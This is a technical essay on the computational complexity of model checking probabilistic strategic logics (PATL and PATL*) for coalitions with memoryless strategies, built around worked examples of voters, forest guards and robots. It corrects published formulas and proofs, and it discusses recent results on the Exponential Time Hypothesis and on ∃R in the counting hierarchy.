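Two of the formulas Belardinelli and colleagues give for this example do not express the intended limits. They use ⟨⟨C⟩⟩≤1/4 X selected for the claim that coalition C can ensure selection with probability at most 1/4. This formula is true of the two voters together because they can both vote no, even though they can also select the candidate with certainty. The claim needs ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩>1/4 X selected instead. They also use ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩≥1 F selected for the claim that C cannot select a candidate whom the committee has already rejected. That formula rules out only selection with probability 1, so it would still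 be true if an appeal could reverse the rejection with probability 0.9. The threshold should be "above 0" to rule out any guaranteed chance of selection.

### A finite number of rules

Suppose the two voters want the committee to select a candidate if both voters like the candidate, and to reject the candidate otherwise. Each voter observes one of two things (I like this candidate, or I don't) and has two actions, so each has 2² = 4 possible rules, which makes 16 possible pairs of rules.

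If both vote according to their own opinion, the committee decides correctly with probability 1 when they agree and 0.6 when they disagree. No other pair of rules guarantees a correct decision with probability above 0.6. If either voter votes no on candidates they like, the committee has at most a 0.4 probability of selecting a candidate whom both like. If both vote yes on candidates they like, a candidate whom only one likes gets at least one yes vote, and the committee rejects that candidate with probability at most 0.6.

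When both voters like the candidate, they therefore have the objective ability to decide correctly with probability 1, but the subjective ability to do so only with probability 0.6. Neither knows that the other likes the candidate, so their rules must also work if the other does not. (If each could toss a biased coin, they could raise 0.6 to about 0.70.)

In general, an agent with k distinguishable observations and m actions has at most mᵏ rules, and the number of combinations available to a coalition is the product of its members' numbers of rules. An algorithm can try every combination, so the problem is decidable. With perfect recall there is no such limit, because an agent can react differently to every sequence of observations, however long. The undecidability proofs for the tape game and the blind agent depended on this.

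A coalition that can force a goal without memory can also force it with memory, by ignoring what it remembers. But some coalitions need memory to force a goal, as in the earlier example of the agent that opened the same wrong door forever. So a finding that a coalition cannot force a goal without memory applies only to agents that follow fixed rules.

Trying every combination soon becomes impractical. With ten candidates, each voter can make 20 different observations and so has 2²⁰ possible rules, or about a million. Together, the two voters have about a trillion possible pairs of rules.

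### Guess and check

Although it may be hard to find a good combination of rules, it is easy to check one. Suppose the committee has one post to fill and interviews Ada before Ben. Voter 1 wants Ben to get the post, and voter 2 acts as the opponent. The algorithm for ⟨⟨1⟩⟩≥d F Ben-hired works as follows:

1. Guess a rule for each member of the coalition. Here the guess is that voter 1 votes no on Ada and yes on Ben.
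2. Prune the model by deleting every action that the rules do not choose.
3. Merge all the opponents into a single agent who sees the whole state. What remains is an MDP.
4. Find the opponent's most damaging response by solving the MDP.
5. Compare the resulting probability with d. For subjective ability, do this for every state that some member of the coalition considers possible.

In step 4, voter 2 lowers Ben's chance the most by voting yes on Ada and no on Ben. A no at Ben's interview leaves him a chance of 0.4 if the committee gets to him. At Ada's interview, a no would send the committee on to Ben for certain. A yes gives Ada the post with probability 0.4, so the committee gets to Ben with probability 0.6, and his overall chance falls to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

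Voter 1 can guarantee nothing with the other three rules. If voter 1 votes yes on Ada, voter 2 can make sure Ada gets the post, and if voter 1 votes no on Ben, voter 2 can make sure Ben does not. The formula is therefore true for d = 0.24 and false for any higher d.

A combination of rules is a short certificate, since it lists one action per observation for each member. Linear programming solves the MDP in polynomial time. Model checking a formula with a single strategic operator is therefore in NP.

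For nested formulas, the algorithm again works from the inside out. Take the formula

⟨⟨1⟩⟩≥0.6 X ⟨⟨2⟩⟩≥0.4 F Ben-hired

at Ada's interview. The inner part holds at Ben's interview, because voter 2 can then vote yes. It does not hold once Ada has the post. By voting no on Ada, voter 1 brings about Ben's interview with probability at least 0.6, so the whole formula is true.

A formula may also state that a coalition has no strategy for achieving a goal. Confirming this requires ruling out every combination of rules, and no short certificate for that is known. An NP oracle can decide whether a strategy exists, and the algorithm queries it at most once for each strategic operator in each state. PATL model checking is therefore in Δ₂ᴾ.

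The proof by Belardinelli and colleagues contains a slip here. They put the MDP step in NP ∩ coNP and conclude that the whole procedure runs in polynomial time with an NP ∩ coNP oracle, a class they equate with Δ₂ᴾ. The two classes are equal only if NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt. The theorem is still correct, because the procedure needs the NP oracle only to guess the rules, and the MDP step takes polynomial time.

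### Why it cannot be easier

Jamroga and Dix had already shown that model checking ATL is Δ₂ᴾ-hard for memoryless agents with imperfect information. The satisfiability game in the opening section establishes only NP-hardness. To prove the stronger result, Jamroga and Dix use a chain of satisfiability problems in which each formula may depend on whether earlier ones are satisfiable. If the verifier declares an earlier formula unsatisfiable, a nested part of the ATL formula requires that the verifier have no winning strategy in the game for that earlier formula.

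Belardinelli and colleagues carry this result over to PATL. A model without chance is a stochastic model in which every transition has probability 1, so it is enough to replace each ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ with ⟨⟨C⟩⟩≥1. If the coalition's rules achieve the goal on every play, they achieve it with probability 1. If the goal fails on some play, the opponents can follow that play move by move, and the goal then fails for certain. (The sticking door showed that probability 1 and "on every play" can differ, but only if there is chance.)

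PATL model checking is Δ₂ᴾ-complete for coalitions with deterministic memoryless strategies. Adding chance does not raise the complexity class, because finding rules that work despite hidden information is already that hard.

### Opponents who remember

A committee filling several posts might want every member to have at least one candidate they like eventually appointed. This goal combines several "eventually" operators, so it requires PATL*. In 2024, Belardinelli and colleagues claimed that PATL* model checking is PSPACE-complete for the same kind of coalition, which would make it no harder than model checking ATL* without chance.

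This conflicts with an older theorem. Costas Courcoubetis and Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1995 that it is 2EXPTIME-complete to determine whether a goal of linear temporal logic holds with probability 1 in an MDP, whatever the agent does. PATL* can express this problem if the agent is the opponent and the coalition is empty:

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩≥1 ψ.

(Taken literally, the 2024 definition of subjective ability makes every formula with an empty coalition true, because the coalition has no members whose uncertainty the strategy must cover. Using a coalition of one onlooker who sees everything and has only one action avoids this problem.) PSPACE is contained in EXPTIME, which is strictly smaller than 2EXPTIME, so the claim and the theorem cannot both be right.

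The published proof is very short. Its algorithm guesses a strategy, prunes the model and then checks that ψ has the required probability for all the opponents' responses. For the complexity of this last step, the proof cites a 1995 theorem by Adnan Aziz and colleagues. Polynomial space is enough if the pruned model is a Markov chain, meaning a system with chance in which nobody has a choice left, but in this model the opponents still have choices.

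Elsewhere in the paper, Belardinelli and colleagues describe the method for deterministic strategies as pruning the model and solving a finite set of Markov chains. That works for PATL because opponents always have a deterministic memoryless response that is as damaging as any other, and there are only finitely many of these. They prove this only for until and release goals. For PATL* goals, opponents can do more damage if they remember the past, which the paper's semantics allows.

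Suppose the committee votes every year on whether to renew a contract, with the same probabilities as before, and the state records only the latest result. Voter 1's rule is always to vote yes, and voter 2 wants two renewals followed by a refusal. If voter 2 has memory, it can vote yes, yes and no, which succeeds with probability 0.6. If voter 2 is deterministic and memoryless, it must vote the same way after every renewal. Voting yes then never leads to a refusal, and voting no succeeds with probability only 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Voter 1's rule therefore prevents this pattern with probability 0.76 if voter 2 has no memory, but only 0.4 if it does.

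The PSPACE claim therefore does not hold under the semantics the paper defines. It would hold if the opponents also had to use deterministic memoryless strategies. An algorithm could then try all combinations of strategies one at a time, reusing the same memory, and each combination would reduce the model to a Markov chain.

Against opponents with memory, the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete. The lower bound is the theorem of Courcoubetis and Yannakakis. For the upper bound, an algorithm can try each of the coalition's exponentially many strategies and solve each resulting MDP in doubly exponential time, so the total time is still doubly exponential.

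ATL* avoids this jump in complexity because, without chance, the opponents can choose a single bad play in advance. With chance, they need a plan that responds to every random outcome, which can be far more complicated than a single play. The doubly exponential complexity comes from the length of the goal, not the size of the model. For any fixed PATL* formula, the automaton for each goal has a fixed size and the MDP step takes polynomial time, so the problem remains in Δ₂ᴾ.

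### What NP-hardness means for running time

The problem is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it unless P = NP. NP-hardness alone does not imply exponential running time, so computer scientists used to argue for that from the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999. ETH is the assumption that, for some c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT (satisfiability with at most three entries in each bracket) needs time 2ᶜⁿ on formulas with n variables. Together with the satisfiability game, ETH implied that finding memoryless strategies takes time exponential in the number of states.

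ETH is false. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Fortnow gives the details in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For any fixed limit on the number of entries per bracket, the algorithm decides whether a formula with n variables and m brackets is satisfiable in time

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √log n).

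The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so the time is eventually below 2ᶜⁿ for every c > 0.

*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) gave an independent refutation. An internal Claude model had found its core algorithm on 16 October without human input. Both companies' results have proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted a simpler, self-contained 18-page proof, as Cook (2026) reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

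Lower bounds that depended on ETH have lost their basis, but Fortnow points out that they may still be true. For some strategy problems, the old lower bound is now known to be false. Suppose a single agent with two actions has to keep p true forever with probability 1. Whether it has a rule that does this can be written as a 3-SAT formula. The formula has one variable for each observation, which gives the action the rule chooses, and one for each state, which records whether the state is in a safe region. For every transition from q to q′ that action c makes possible, a three-literal clause requires q′ to be in the region if q is in it and the rule chooses c in q. The initial state must be in the region, and every state where p is false must be outside it. The formula has at most twice as many variables as the model has states, so the new algorithm solves it in subexponential time.

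A threshold such as 0.24 is harder to translate because the formula has to encode probability calculations. The extra variables could easily outweigh the small saving in the exponent. Fortnow describes the same obstacle for other NP problems, such as finding the shortest tour through a set of cities. The usual translations into 3-SAT add so many variables that the new algorithm is no improvement on existing methods.

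In practice, nothing changes even for 3-SAT. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the running time above just tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and brackets, far more than any computer could store.

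## Forest guards: agents without memory who randomise

An opponent who knows a coalition's fixed rules can plan around them. Belardinelli and colleagues illustrate this with a forest divided into four zones. Each night Ann guards the north-east (NE) or the south-east (SE), Bob guards the north-west (NW) or the south-west (SW), and Carol attacks one of the four. All three choose at the same time, and an attack on a guarded zone fails.

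| Ann and Bob guard | NE and NW | NE and SW | SE and NW | SE and SW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open zones | SE and SW | SE and NW | NE and SW | NE and NW |

A fixed rule always leaves the same two zones open. Belardinelli and colleagues imagine that Carol discovers these zones through earlier attacks, but in PATL she does not need to, because the opponents respond to strategies the coalition has already committed to. Guards who follow fixed rules therefore cannot guarantee any positive probability of getting through a single night without loss.

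If each guard tosses a fair coin every night, Carol meets a guard with probability 1/2 in any zone. The guards cannot do better, because in at least one of the two eastern zones Ann is present with probability at most 1/2, and Carol can attack that zone. This holds whether Ann and Bob toss separate coins or share one.

Suppose every attack on an open zone succeeds, and let *loss* be true after a successful attack. Then ⟨⟨Ann, Bob⟩⟩≥1/2 X ¬loss is true. The probability of getting through n nights without loss is 1/2ⁿ, which is less than one in a thousand for ten nights and approaches zero as n grows, so ⟨⟨Ann, Bob⟩⟩>0 G ¬loss is false. Belardinelli and colleagues also allow attacks on open zones to fail by chance, but this only delays the loss. If one in ten such attacks succeeds, the guards have a 95% chance of getting through one night and about a 0.6% chance of getting through a hundred.

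Yet each guard can keep one zone safe forever. If Ann always guards NE, no attack there can succeed, so ⟨⟨Ann⟩⟩≥1 G ¬loss-NE is true. Bob can do the same for NW. To guarantee this, a guard must choose the same zone with probability 1 every night. If Ann guards NE with probability 0.99 and Carol attacks it every night, the zone stays safe for a hundred nights with probability 0.37 and forever with probability 0.

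### Strategies as unknowns

Suppose Ann has learned Carol's plans for the next three nights: an attack on NE, followed by two attacks on SE. Ann succeeds by repelling the first attack and at least one of the other two. But the three nights look alike to Ann, who keeps no calendar and must therefore guard NE with the same probability x every night. If v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the probabilities of success from the first, second and third night on, then

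v₃ = 1 − x, v₂ = (1 − x) + x·v₃, v₁ = x·v₂,

and hence v₁ = x − x³. Both fixed rules (x = 0 and x = 1) give 0. The best choice is x = 1/√3, or about 0.577, which gives a probability of about 0.385.

Guessing and checking, as in the hiring committee example, does not work here because the best x has infinitely many digits. A simple fraction meets some thresholds (x = 0.6 gives 0.384), but in larger systems a strategy that meets the threshold may have too many digits to write down in polynomial time. As with the two doors, an algorithm can instead leave x unknown and test whether the equations have a solution with 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and v₁ ≥ d.

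Belardinelli and colleagues do this for PATL in general. For a formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩≥d (p₁ U p₂), the unknowns are:

- x(a, q, α), the probability that coalition member a chooses action α in state q. These are at least 0 and add up to 1 for each a and q. If a cannot tell q from q′, then x(a, q, α) = x(a, q′, α).
- y(q, β), the probability that the opponents choose the joint action β in q. These also form a probability distribution in each state, but there are no equalities between states because the opponents see everything. (The paper gives each opponent its own unknowns, which comes to the same thing.)
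- v(q), the probability of success from q. It is 1 where p₂ is true and 0 where both p₁ and p₂ are false.

In every other state,

v(q) = Σ_α Σ_β (∏ₐ x(a, q, αₐ)) · y(q, β) · Σ_q′ δ(q, (α, β))(q′) · v(q′),

where α ranges over the coalition's joint actions. The product is there because each member randomises separately. As with fixed rules, the opponents need no memory for until and release goals.

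For objective ability, the last condition is v(q₀) ≥ d, where q₀ is the actual state. For subjective ability, v(q) ≥ d must hold for every state q that some member considers possible.

### The order of the quantifiers

The formula that Belardinelli and colleagues print has its quantifiers in the order

∃v ∃x ∀y,

followed by all the conditions. This order is wrong because it fixes the probabilities of success before the opponents have chosen, although those probabilities depend on what the opponents choose.

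The mistake has no effect on v in the original forest game, where fair coins give 1/2 against every attack. But suppose half of all attacks on open western zones fail. With fair coins, the guards now get through a night with probability 1/2 if Carol attacks in the east and 3/4 if Carol attacks in the west. No single v equals both probabilities, and no other strategy gives the same probability in all four zones. The printed formula is therefore false for every threshold, even d = 0, although the guards can guarantee 1/2.

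The correct order is

∃x ∀y ∃v.

Two smaller repairs are also necessary. The formula should assume that y is a probability distribution, but as printed it claims that this holds for all real numbers y, which is always false. The construction also adds a sink, a state that the play enters once the goal has succeeded or failed. The sink's value should be 0, but its printed equation reduces to v = v, which allows any value.

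### False solutions

The same problem can arise in any state that leads back to itself. Suppose Carol may also stay at home for a night, an attack on a guarded zone leads to her arrest, and a successful attack ends the game. Can the guards force an arrest with probability at least 1/2?

They cannot, because Carol can stay at home forever. But if the guards toss fair coins and Carol stays at home with probability w, the equation is

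v = w·v + (1 − w)/2.

For w < 1 the only solution is v = 1/2. For w = 1 the equation becomes v = v, which v = 1/2 still satisfies. So whatever Carol chooses, there is a solution with v ≥ 1/2, and the formula with the quantifier order ∃x ∀y ∃v is true when it should be false.

Discounting, the earlier remedy for such loops, helps only with strict thresholds. Brice and colleagues prove that a team can win with probability above d exactly when its discounted value is above d for some discount factor λ below 1. The equivalence fails for "at least d" because, if the best probability is exactly 1/2 and success takes at least one step, the discounted value is below 1/2 for every λ.

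There is a simpler repair for lower thresholds. Since the true probabilities are the smallest non-negative solution, one can require every non-negative solution to meet the threshold:

∃x ∀y ∀v (if y is a distribution, v ≥ 0 and the equations hold, then v(q₀) ≥ d).

In the example, v = 0 is a solution when w = 1, so the formula is now correctly false. For upper limits, as in ⟨⟨C⟩⟩≤d F p, the version with ∃v was already correct, because if any solution is at most d, the smallest one is too.

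### Bounds from 2024

The number of unknowns is polynomial in the size of the model. Belardinelli and colleagues apply James Renegar's 1992 algorithm for sentences about real numbers, which takes exponential time when the number of alternations between ∃ and ∀ is fixed. Model checking PATL for coalitions with randomised memoryless strategies is therefore in EXPTIME, for both objective and subjective ability. The repairs add at most one alternation, so they do not affect this bound.

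If the coalition contains every agent, there are no opponents, so the formula has no ∀. The question is then an instance of ∃R, which lies in PSPACE. This includes the case of a single agent facing only chance.

The lower bound is Δ₂ᴾ-hardness, as for fixed rules, and the proof again starts from ATL without chance. The proof relies on the claim that if a randomised strategy achieves a goal with probability 1, so does every fixed rule that uses only actions the randomised strategy might choose. This claim fails when play can return to an earlier state, as in the two-door example with repeated attempts, where tossing coins wins with probability 1 but neither fixed rule does.

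The claim holds if every play is decided within a fixed number of steps, because any losing play under the fixed rule would then also have positive probability under the randomised strategy. The satisfiability games of Jamroga and Dix meet this condition, so the lower bound still holds.

### Removing the opponents from the formula

The ∀ is unnecessary because, once the coalition has committed to x, inequalities can certify how much damage the opponents can do. The following derivation does not appear in the paper by Belardinelli and colleagues.

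Replace the equation for v(q) with one inequality for each joint action β of the opponents:

v(q) ≤ Σ_α (∏ₐ x(a, q, αₐ)) · Σ_q′ δ(q, (α, β))(q′) · v(q′).

The inequalities no longer contain the unknowns y. There are only polynomially many of them, because the model already lists a distribution for every joint action. They ensure that the expected value of v does not fall from one step to the next, whatever the opponents do.

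This does not yet rule out false solutions. In the forest, Carol's four attacks give v ≤ x and v ≤ 1 − x for Ann's zones, and the same inequalities with Bob's probability in place of x for the other two. Staying at home gives v ≤ v, which always holds, so v = 1/2 is still possible.

The support of the strategy x, meaning the actions it plays with positive probability, determines the states where the opponents can avoid the goal forever. In those states v must be 0. One could guess the support and work out these states separately. Brice and colleagues reject this option because they place it in a larger class, NP with an oracle for ∃R. But the formula can include the guess, since the equation s(1 − s) = 0 forces a real number s to be 0 or 1.

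A rank r(q) ≥ 0 for each state does the same job more directly. Brice and colleagues use ranks to find strategies that win with probability 1, and here they work for any threshold. The extra condition is that if v(q) > 0 and q is not a goal state, then for every β there is some next state q′ of positive probability with

v(q′) > 0 and r(q′) ≤ r(q) − 1.

Since the rank cannot fall forever, the play has a positive chance of reaching the goal within a fixed number of steps from every state with v(q) > 0, whatever the opponents do. With probability 1, the play therefore reaches either the goal, where v = 1, or a state where v = 0. Because v does not fall on average, the play reaches the goal with probability at least v(q₀).

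Conversely, if a strategy guarantees probability d, the true probabilities satisfy all the inequalities. We can set r(q) to the smallest number of steps within which the coalition has a positive chance of success against every response.

In the forest, staying at home leads back to the same state, so the rank does not fall and v must be 0, which is correct. Now suppose the police find Carol with probability 1/100 each night she stays at home. Staying at home then has a positive chance of leading to an arrest, and its inequality is v ≤ 0.01 + 0.99v, which allows any v up to 1. The attacks still require v ≤ 1/2, so the guards can force an arrest with probability 1/2.

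Safety goals do not need ranks. To show that the opponents can reach a bad state with probability at most e, it is enough to find numbers u(q) ≥ 0 with u = 1 in bad states, u(q₀) ≤ e, and u(q) at least the average of u at the next step for every β. Loops do not make this proof unsound, because a false solution can only overestimate the opponents' probability of reaching a bad state.

Every unknown now has the quantifier ∃. Deciding a PATL formula with a single strategic operator is therefore in ∃R, with or without opponents. For nested formulas, an algorithm can again work from the inside out, solving one such problem for each operator and state. Since each takes polynomial space and the algorithm can reuse the space, model checking is in PSPACE overall. (PSPACE was already within reach in 2024, because Renegar's method can be run in polynomial space when the number of alternations is fixed.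 The use of the certificate is that it removes the alternation.)

### An exact match with ∃R

In a footnote, Belardinelli and colleagues write that a completeness result would surprise them, since the exact complexity of planning for memoryless agents in POMDPs has long been open. There is, however, an ∃R-completeness result for formulas with a single operator and an "at least" threshold.

In a parametric Markov chain, some transition probabilities are unknowns such as x and 1 − x, and the same unknown may occur in many states. Sebastian Junges, Joost-Pieter Katoen, Guillermo Pérez and Tobias Winkler studied whether some choice of values for the unknowns makes the probability of reaching a target at least d. According to *On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2019), deciding this is ∃R-complete. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class*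 (2024) lists the problem as ∃R-complete even for chains without loops and d = 1/2, provided that no transition is given probability 0.

Such a chain can be turned into a game for one agent. In each state with probabilities x and 1 − x, the agent has two actions, one for each transition, and all states with the same x look alike to the agent. A randomised memoryless strategy then assigns a value to each unknown. Berthon and colleagues report ∃R-completeness for one agent with bounded memory, citing a thesis by Junges. Together with the upper bound above, this result makes the problem ∃R-complete for coalitions with opponents too. The game with opponents corresponds to a parametric MDP in which the coalition's probabilities are the unknowns and the opponents make the choices.

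For thresholds of the form "above d", the 2019 paper proves only NP-hardness.

### The counting hierarchy

In autumn 2026, the known upper bound on ∃R improved from PSPACE to one based on the counting hierarchy, which Klaus Wagner defined in 1986. The first level of the hierarchy is PP, the class of problems that a coin-tossing polynomial-time algorithm answers correctly with probability above 1/2. The margin above 1/2 may be tiny, so repeating the algorithm may not make the answer reliable. Each further level is PP with an oracle for the level below. Wikipedia's *Counting hierarchy* notes that all the levels lie inside PSPACE.

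*Hilbert's Nullstellensatz is in the Counting Hierarchy* (February 2026) explains the power of these classes through majority quantifiers, which state that a condition holds for most strings of a given length. One such quantifier can take a majority vote over exponentially many bits, as long as each bit is easy to compute. The paper uses this to decide whether polynomial equations have a solution in complex numbers. *Intractability of Hilbert's Nullstellensatz implies algebraic hardness of permanent* (June 2026) still lists the same question for real numbers as open and calls this extension the most exciting direction.

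Two answers came within four months. OpenAI's release of 6 October contains a manuscript that *OpenAI Math Collection* lists as *Existential–universal real sentences in the counting hierarchy*. *∃ℝ ⊆ CH* (Meiburg, 2026) gives a similar proof, which ChatGPT had essentially written by 29 September. Both proofs cover sentences with any fixed number of alternations between ∃ and ∀. OpenAI's manuscript places ∃ℝ in level 26 of the counting hierarchy, and Meiburg's paper places it in level 4.

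The difficulty is that a solution may involve numbers too long to write down. Meiburg's proof first turns the constraints into a single polynomial F that is never negative and is 0 exactly at the solutions. After a small adjustment, there are at most 5ⁿ candidate points for n variables, counting those with complex coordinates. The constraints have a solution exactly when F is extremely small at some real candidate.

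The next step treats the candidates as roots of a polynomial in one variable. Its coefficients are exponentially long, but an algorithm in the counting hierarchy can compute any single bit of them. The algorithm must then find the sign of a product over all the roots. Non-real roots come in pairs that do not make the product negative, while each suitable real root contributes a negative factor. The product is therefore negative exactly when the number of suitable real roots is odd. The signs from two suitable roots would cancel, so before finding the sign, the algorithm guesses a short list of extra conditions that only one suitable root meets.

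Meiburg puts a sentence with w blocks of quantifiers in level 9w + 17. The repaired formula ∃x ∀y ∀v has two blocks, so the question of what the forest guards can force would be in level 35. The certificate with ranks has only one block and lowers this to level 4.

Nested formulas also stay in level 4. Meiburg's more precise result places ∃R in the class of problems that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm with an oracle for level 3 can solve with a small probability of error. Such an algorithm can answer polynomially many questions while keeping its total error small.

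PATL model checking for randomised memoryless coalitions is thus unlikely to be PSPACE-complete, because PSPACE would then collapse to level 4 of the counting hierarchy. The same is true of the games with simultaneous moves and full observation, for which ∃R had been the best known upper bound. Meiburg also places the comparison of sums of square roots, which arose in those games, in randomised polynomial time with an oracle for PP. These results do not give a practical algorithm, since even the lowest level requires counting over exponentially many possibilities.

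### PATL* with randomised strategies

A forest authority might want each guard to save at least one zone forever, without specifying which one. This goal combines several "always" operators and so requires PATL*. The guards can achieve it with fixed rules, but they may have to randomise to achieve other PATL* goals.

Belardinelli and colleagues left the complexity of this case open. They guessed that it lies between PSPACE and 2EXPTIME, and proposed extending their encoding to initial parts of plays long enough to settle the probability of the goal. The lower end of that range is too low, because the problem is 2EXPTIME-hard against opponents with memory, as it is for fixed rules. This follows from the theorem of Courcoubetis and Yannakakis about MDPs, which corresponds to an empty coalition, where it does not matter whether members may randomise.

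We can again derive an upper bound, using a parity automaton for the goal ψ instead of initial parts of plays. Combining the model with this automaton gives at most doubly exponentially many states. The procedure then tries every possible support for the coalition's strategy. Each support determines the set U of combined states from which the opponents can make ψ fail with probability 1. The opponents' highest overall probability of making ψ fail is their highest probability of reaching U, and the inequalities for safety goals bound this probability.

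This produces existential sentences of doubly exponential size, which an algorithm can decide in doubly exponential space. The problem is therefore decidable, but it is unclear whether doubly exponential time is enough. For a fixed goal, the automaton has a fixed size, so polynomial space is enough. Belardinelli and colleagues had hoped for exponential time in that case.

### Whether an agent can tell what happened

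The guards may also want to know whether an attack has succeeded. With subjective ability, PATL can already express what an agent knows about the current state. The formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩>0 (⊥ U Φ), where ⊥ is always false, is true only if Φ is true now in every state that agent a considers possible. Belardinelli and colleagues use this knowledge operator to state that a guard can ensure, with a given probability, that it always knows which zones have been destroyed.

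*Probabilistic Strategy Logic with Degrees of Observability* (Mu, Motamed and colleagues, 2024) extends Probabilistic Strategy Logic, which has variables for strategies, with two operators for what an agent can tell from a whole play. The formula ⊙ᵢΦ means that no play where Φ holds looks the same to agent i as a play where Φ fails. For a given agent and given strategies, the term D(Φ) is the probability, conditional on Φ holding, that the agent's observations rule out every play where Φ fails.

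In their example, agent 1 sends a message and agent 2 tries to copy it. With probability 0.1 the copy succeeds and triggers a warning, and with probability 0.1 it succeeds silently. Otherwise it fails, which looks the same to agent 1 as a silent success. Agent 1 therefore detects a successful copy with probability 0.1/0.2 = 1/2.

One can then ask whether, whatever strategy agent 1 uses, the other agents can respond so that if Φ has probability at least 0.9, its degree of observability for agent 1 is at most 0.1. PATL cannot express this because it cannot compare two different quantities under the same strategies.

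In one example, Mu and colleagues write ∃x₁ ∀x₂ … ∀xₙ ⊙₁Ψ to say that agent 1 has a strategy that makes Ψ observable. But when Ψ is an ordinary temporal goal, the quantifiers have no effect, because ⊙ compares all plays that are possible in the model, including those that the chosen strategies rule out. The degree of observability does depend on the strategies, but only through the probabilities. A theft counts as hidden even if the play it resembles could never occur under the strategies in use, so an observer who knows those strategies may be able to infer more than the definition allows for.

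Model checking Probabilistic Strategy Logic is undecidable in general but decidable if all strategies are memoryless. Mu and colleagues translate each formula into a sentence about real numbers, again with the strategies' probabilities as unknowns. Deciding whether the sentence is true takes space triply exponential in the length of the formula and doubly exponential in the size of the system. For Probabilistic Strategy Logic without the new operators, the space is singly exponential in the size of the system. The new operators add an exponential because the translation must make an automaton deterministic inside the sentence to track what an observer can rule out, which adds many more unknowns.

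The opponents in this version are also weaker than in PATL, because they too must follow memoryless strategies based on what they observe. Suppose only the eastern zones are at risk and chance decides each night which of them Ann can reach. Every attack succeeds if Carol sees the outcome, as an opponent in PATL would, but half of the attacks fail if she does not.

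## Two robots without a shared source of randomness

The forest guards do equally well with separate coins or a shared one. In an example by Brice and colleagues, a team can guarantee success with probability 1 if its members share a coin, but only 1/3 if they have separate ones. Two robots, R2D2 and C3PO, have to push an object through a sliding door. At each step an adversary opens either the left or the right side, and at the same moment each robot pushes left or right.

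- If both push towards the open side, the object goes through and they win.
- If both push towards the closed side, nothing happens and they try again.
- If they push in different directions, the object breaks and they lose.

Both robots see the whole state. The only thing hidden from a robot is how the other's coin lands.

Suppose first that the two robots share a coin the adversary cannot see, and both push left on heads and right on tails. The object never breaks and each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2, so they eventually succeed with probability 1.

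Now suppose each robot tosses its own coin. R2D2 pushes left with probability p and C3PO with probability q, and the left side is always open. If v is their probability of eventual success, then

v = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)v, and hence v = pq/(p + q − pq).

With fair coins, this is 1/3 whatever the adversary does, because each attempt succeeds with probability 1/4 and breaks the object with probability 1/2.

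Brice and colleagues state without proof that the robots cannot guarantee more. A short calculation confirms it. Let m = (p + q)/2, and suppose m ≤ 1/2 (otherwise swap left and right). The adversary opens the left side. An attempt succeeds with probability pq, which is at most m², and breaks the object with probability 2m − 2pq. The second number is at least twice the first, because

(2m − 2pq) − 2pq ≥ 2m − 4m² = 2m(1 − 2m) ≥ 0.

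The adversary can do this at every step, even if the robots change p and q as they go. The robots are therefore at least twice as likely overall to break the object as to get it through, so they succeed with probability at most 1/3.

If the adversary commits to a strategy first, the robots can both push towards whichever side is more likely to be open at each step. They don't need to randomise, the object never breaks, and each attempt succeeds with probability at least 1/2. The min-max value is therefore 1, while the max-min value, which PATL measures, is 1/3. For a single player who may randomise, the two values are always equal in reachability games.

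### Two readings of PATL

If each member of the coalition has its own strategy, as PATL's definitions suggest, the formula ⟨⟨R2D2, C3PO⟩⟩≥1 F through is false. But many proofs about PATL merge the coalition into one player who chooses a joint action. That player can choose (left, left) and (right, right) with probability 1/2 each, which makes the formula true.

Separate coins cannot produce this distribution. When the robots randomise independently,

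P(left, left) · P(right, right) = P(left, right) · P(right, left),

since both sides equal pq(1 − p)(1 − q). If the robots sometimes both push left and sometimes both push right, they must therefore sometimes push in different directions.

Brice and colleagues found that in the original work on both PATL and PAMC, the proofs assume a shared coin, "perhaps inadvertently", but the definitions do not. The ambiguity carried over into later papers, whose results all seem to assume shared randomness but whose definitions do not always fit that assumption. Brice and colleagues cite *On Probabilistic Alternating Simulations* (2010) as a paper whose definitions do not fit.

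The ambiguity matters only when at least two members randomise at the same moment. Bounds taken from two-player games then apply only if the members share their randomness. In turn-based games only one member acts at a time, and deterministic strategies involve no randomness, so the results for the turn-based river and the hiring committee hold on either reading. The equations for the forest guards multiply the members' probabilities, so they already describe members who randomise independently.

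The right reading depends on the system. *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* gives the example of sensors that lose contact with each other when a network splits. But robots from the same workshop could carry identical lists of random pushes. Such a list would work as a shared coin, as long as the robots keep count of the steps and the adversary never sees the list.

There are also cases in between. In *Dicey Games*, Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini (2026) consider a team of three playing against the Devil. All four players say "heads" or "tails" at the same time, and the team wins if all four choices match.

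| Who shares a source of randomness | Nobody | One pair | Each pair has its own | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability the team can guarantee | 1/8 | 1/4 | about 0.278 | 1/2 |

When each pair has its own source, there are three random numbers between 0 and 1, and each member sees two of them. In the best strategy, a member says "heads" if both numbers they see are at least α, and "tails" otherwise. All three say "heads" if all three numbers are at least α, which has probability (1 − α)³. All three say "tails" if at least two numbers are below α, which has probability 3α² − 2α³. The two probabilities are equal when α³ − 3α + 1 = 0, so α is about 0.347.

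### Deciding whether a team can beat a threshold

Brice and colleagues study the threshold problem for teams whose members see the whole state but randomise separately. They prove that if a team can reach its goal with probability above t, it can do so with memoryless strategies. The usual proof for a single player relies on the max-min and min-max values being equal, so they needed a different proof.

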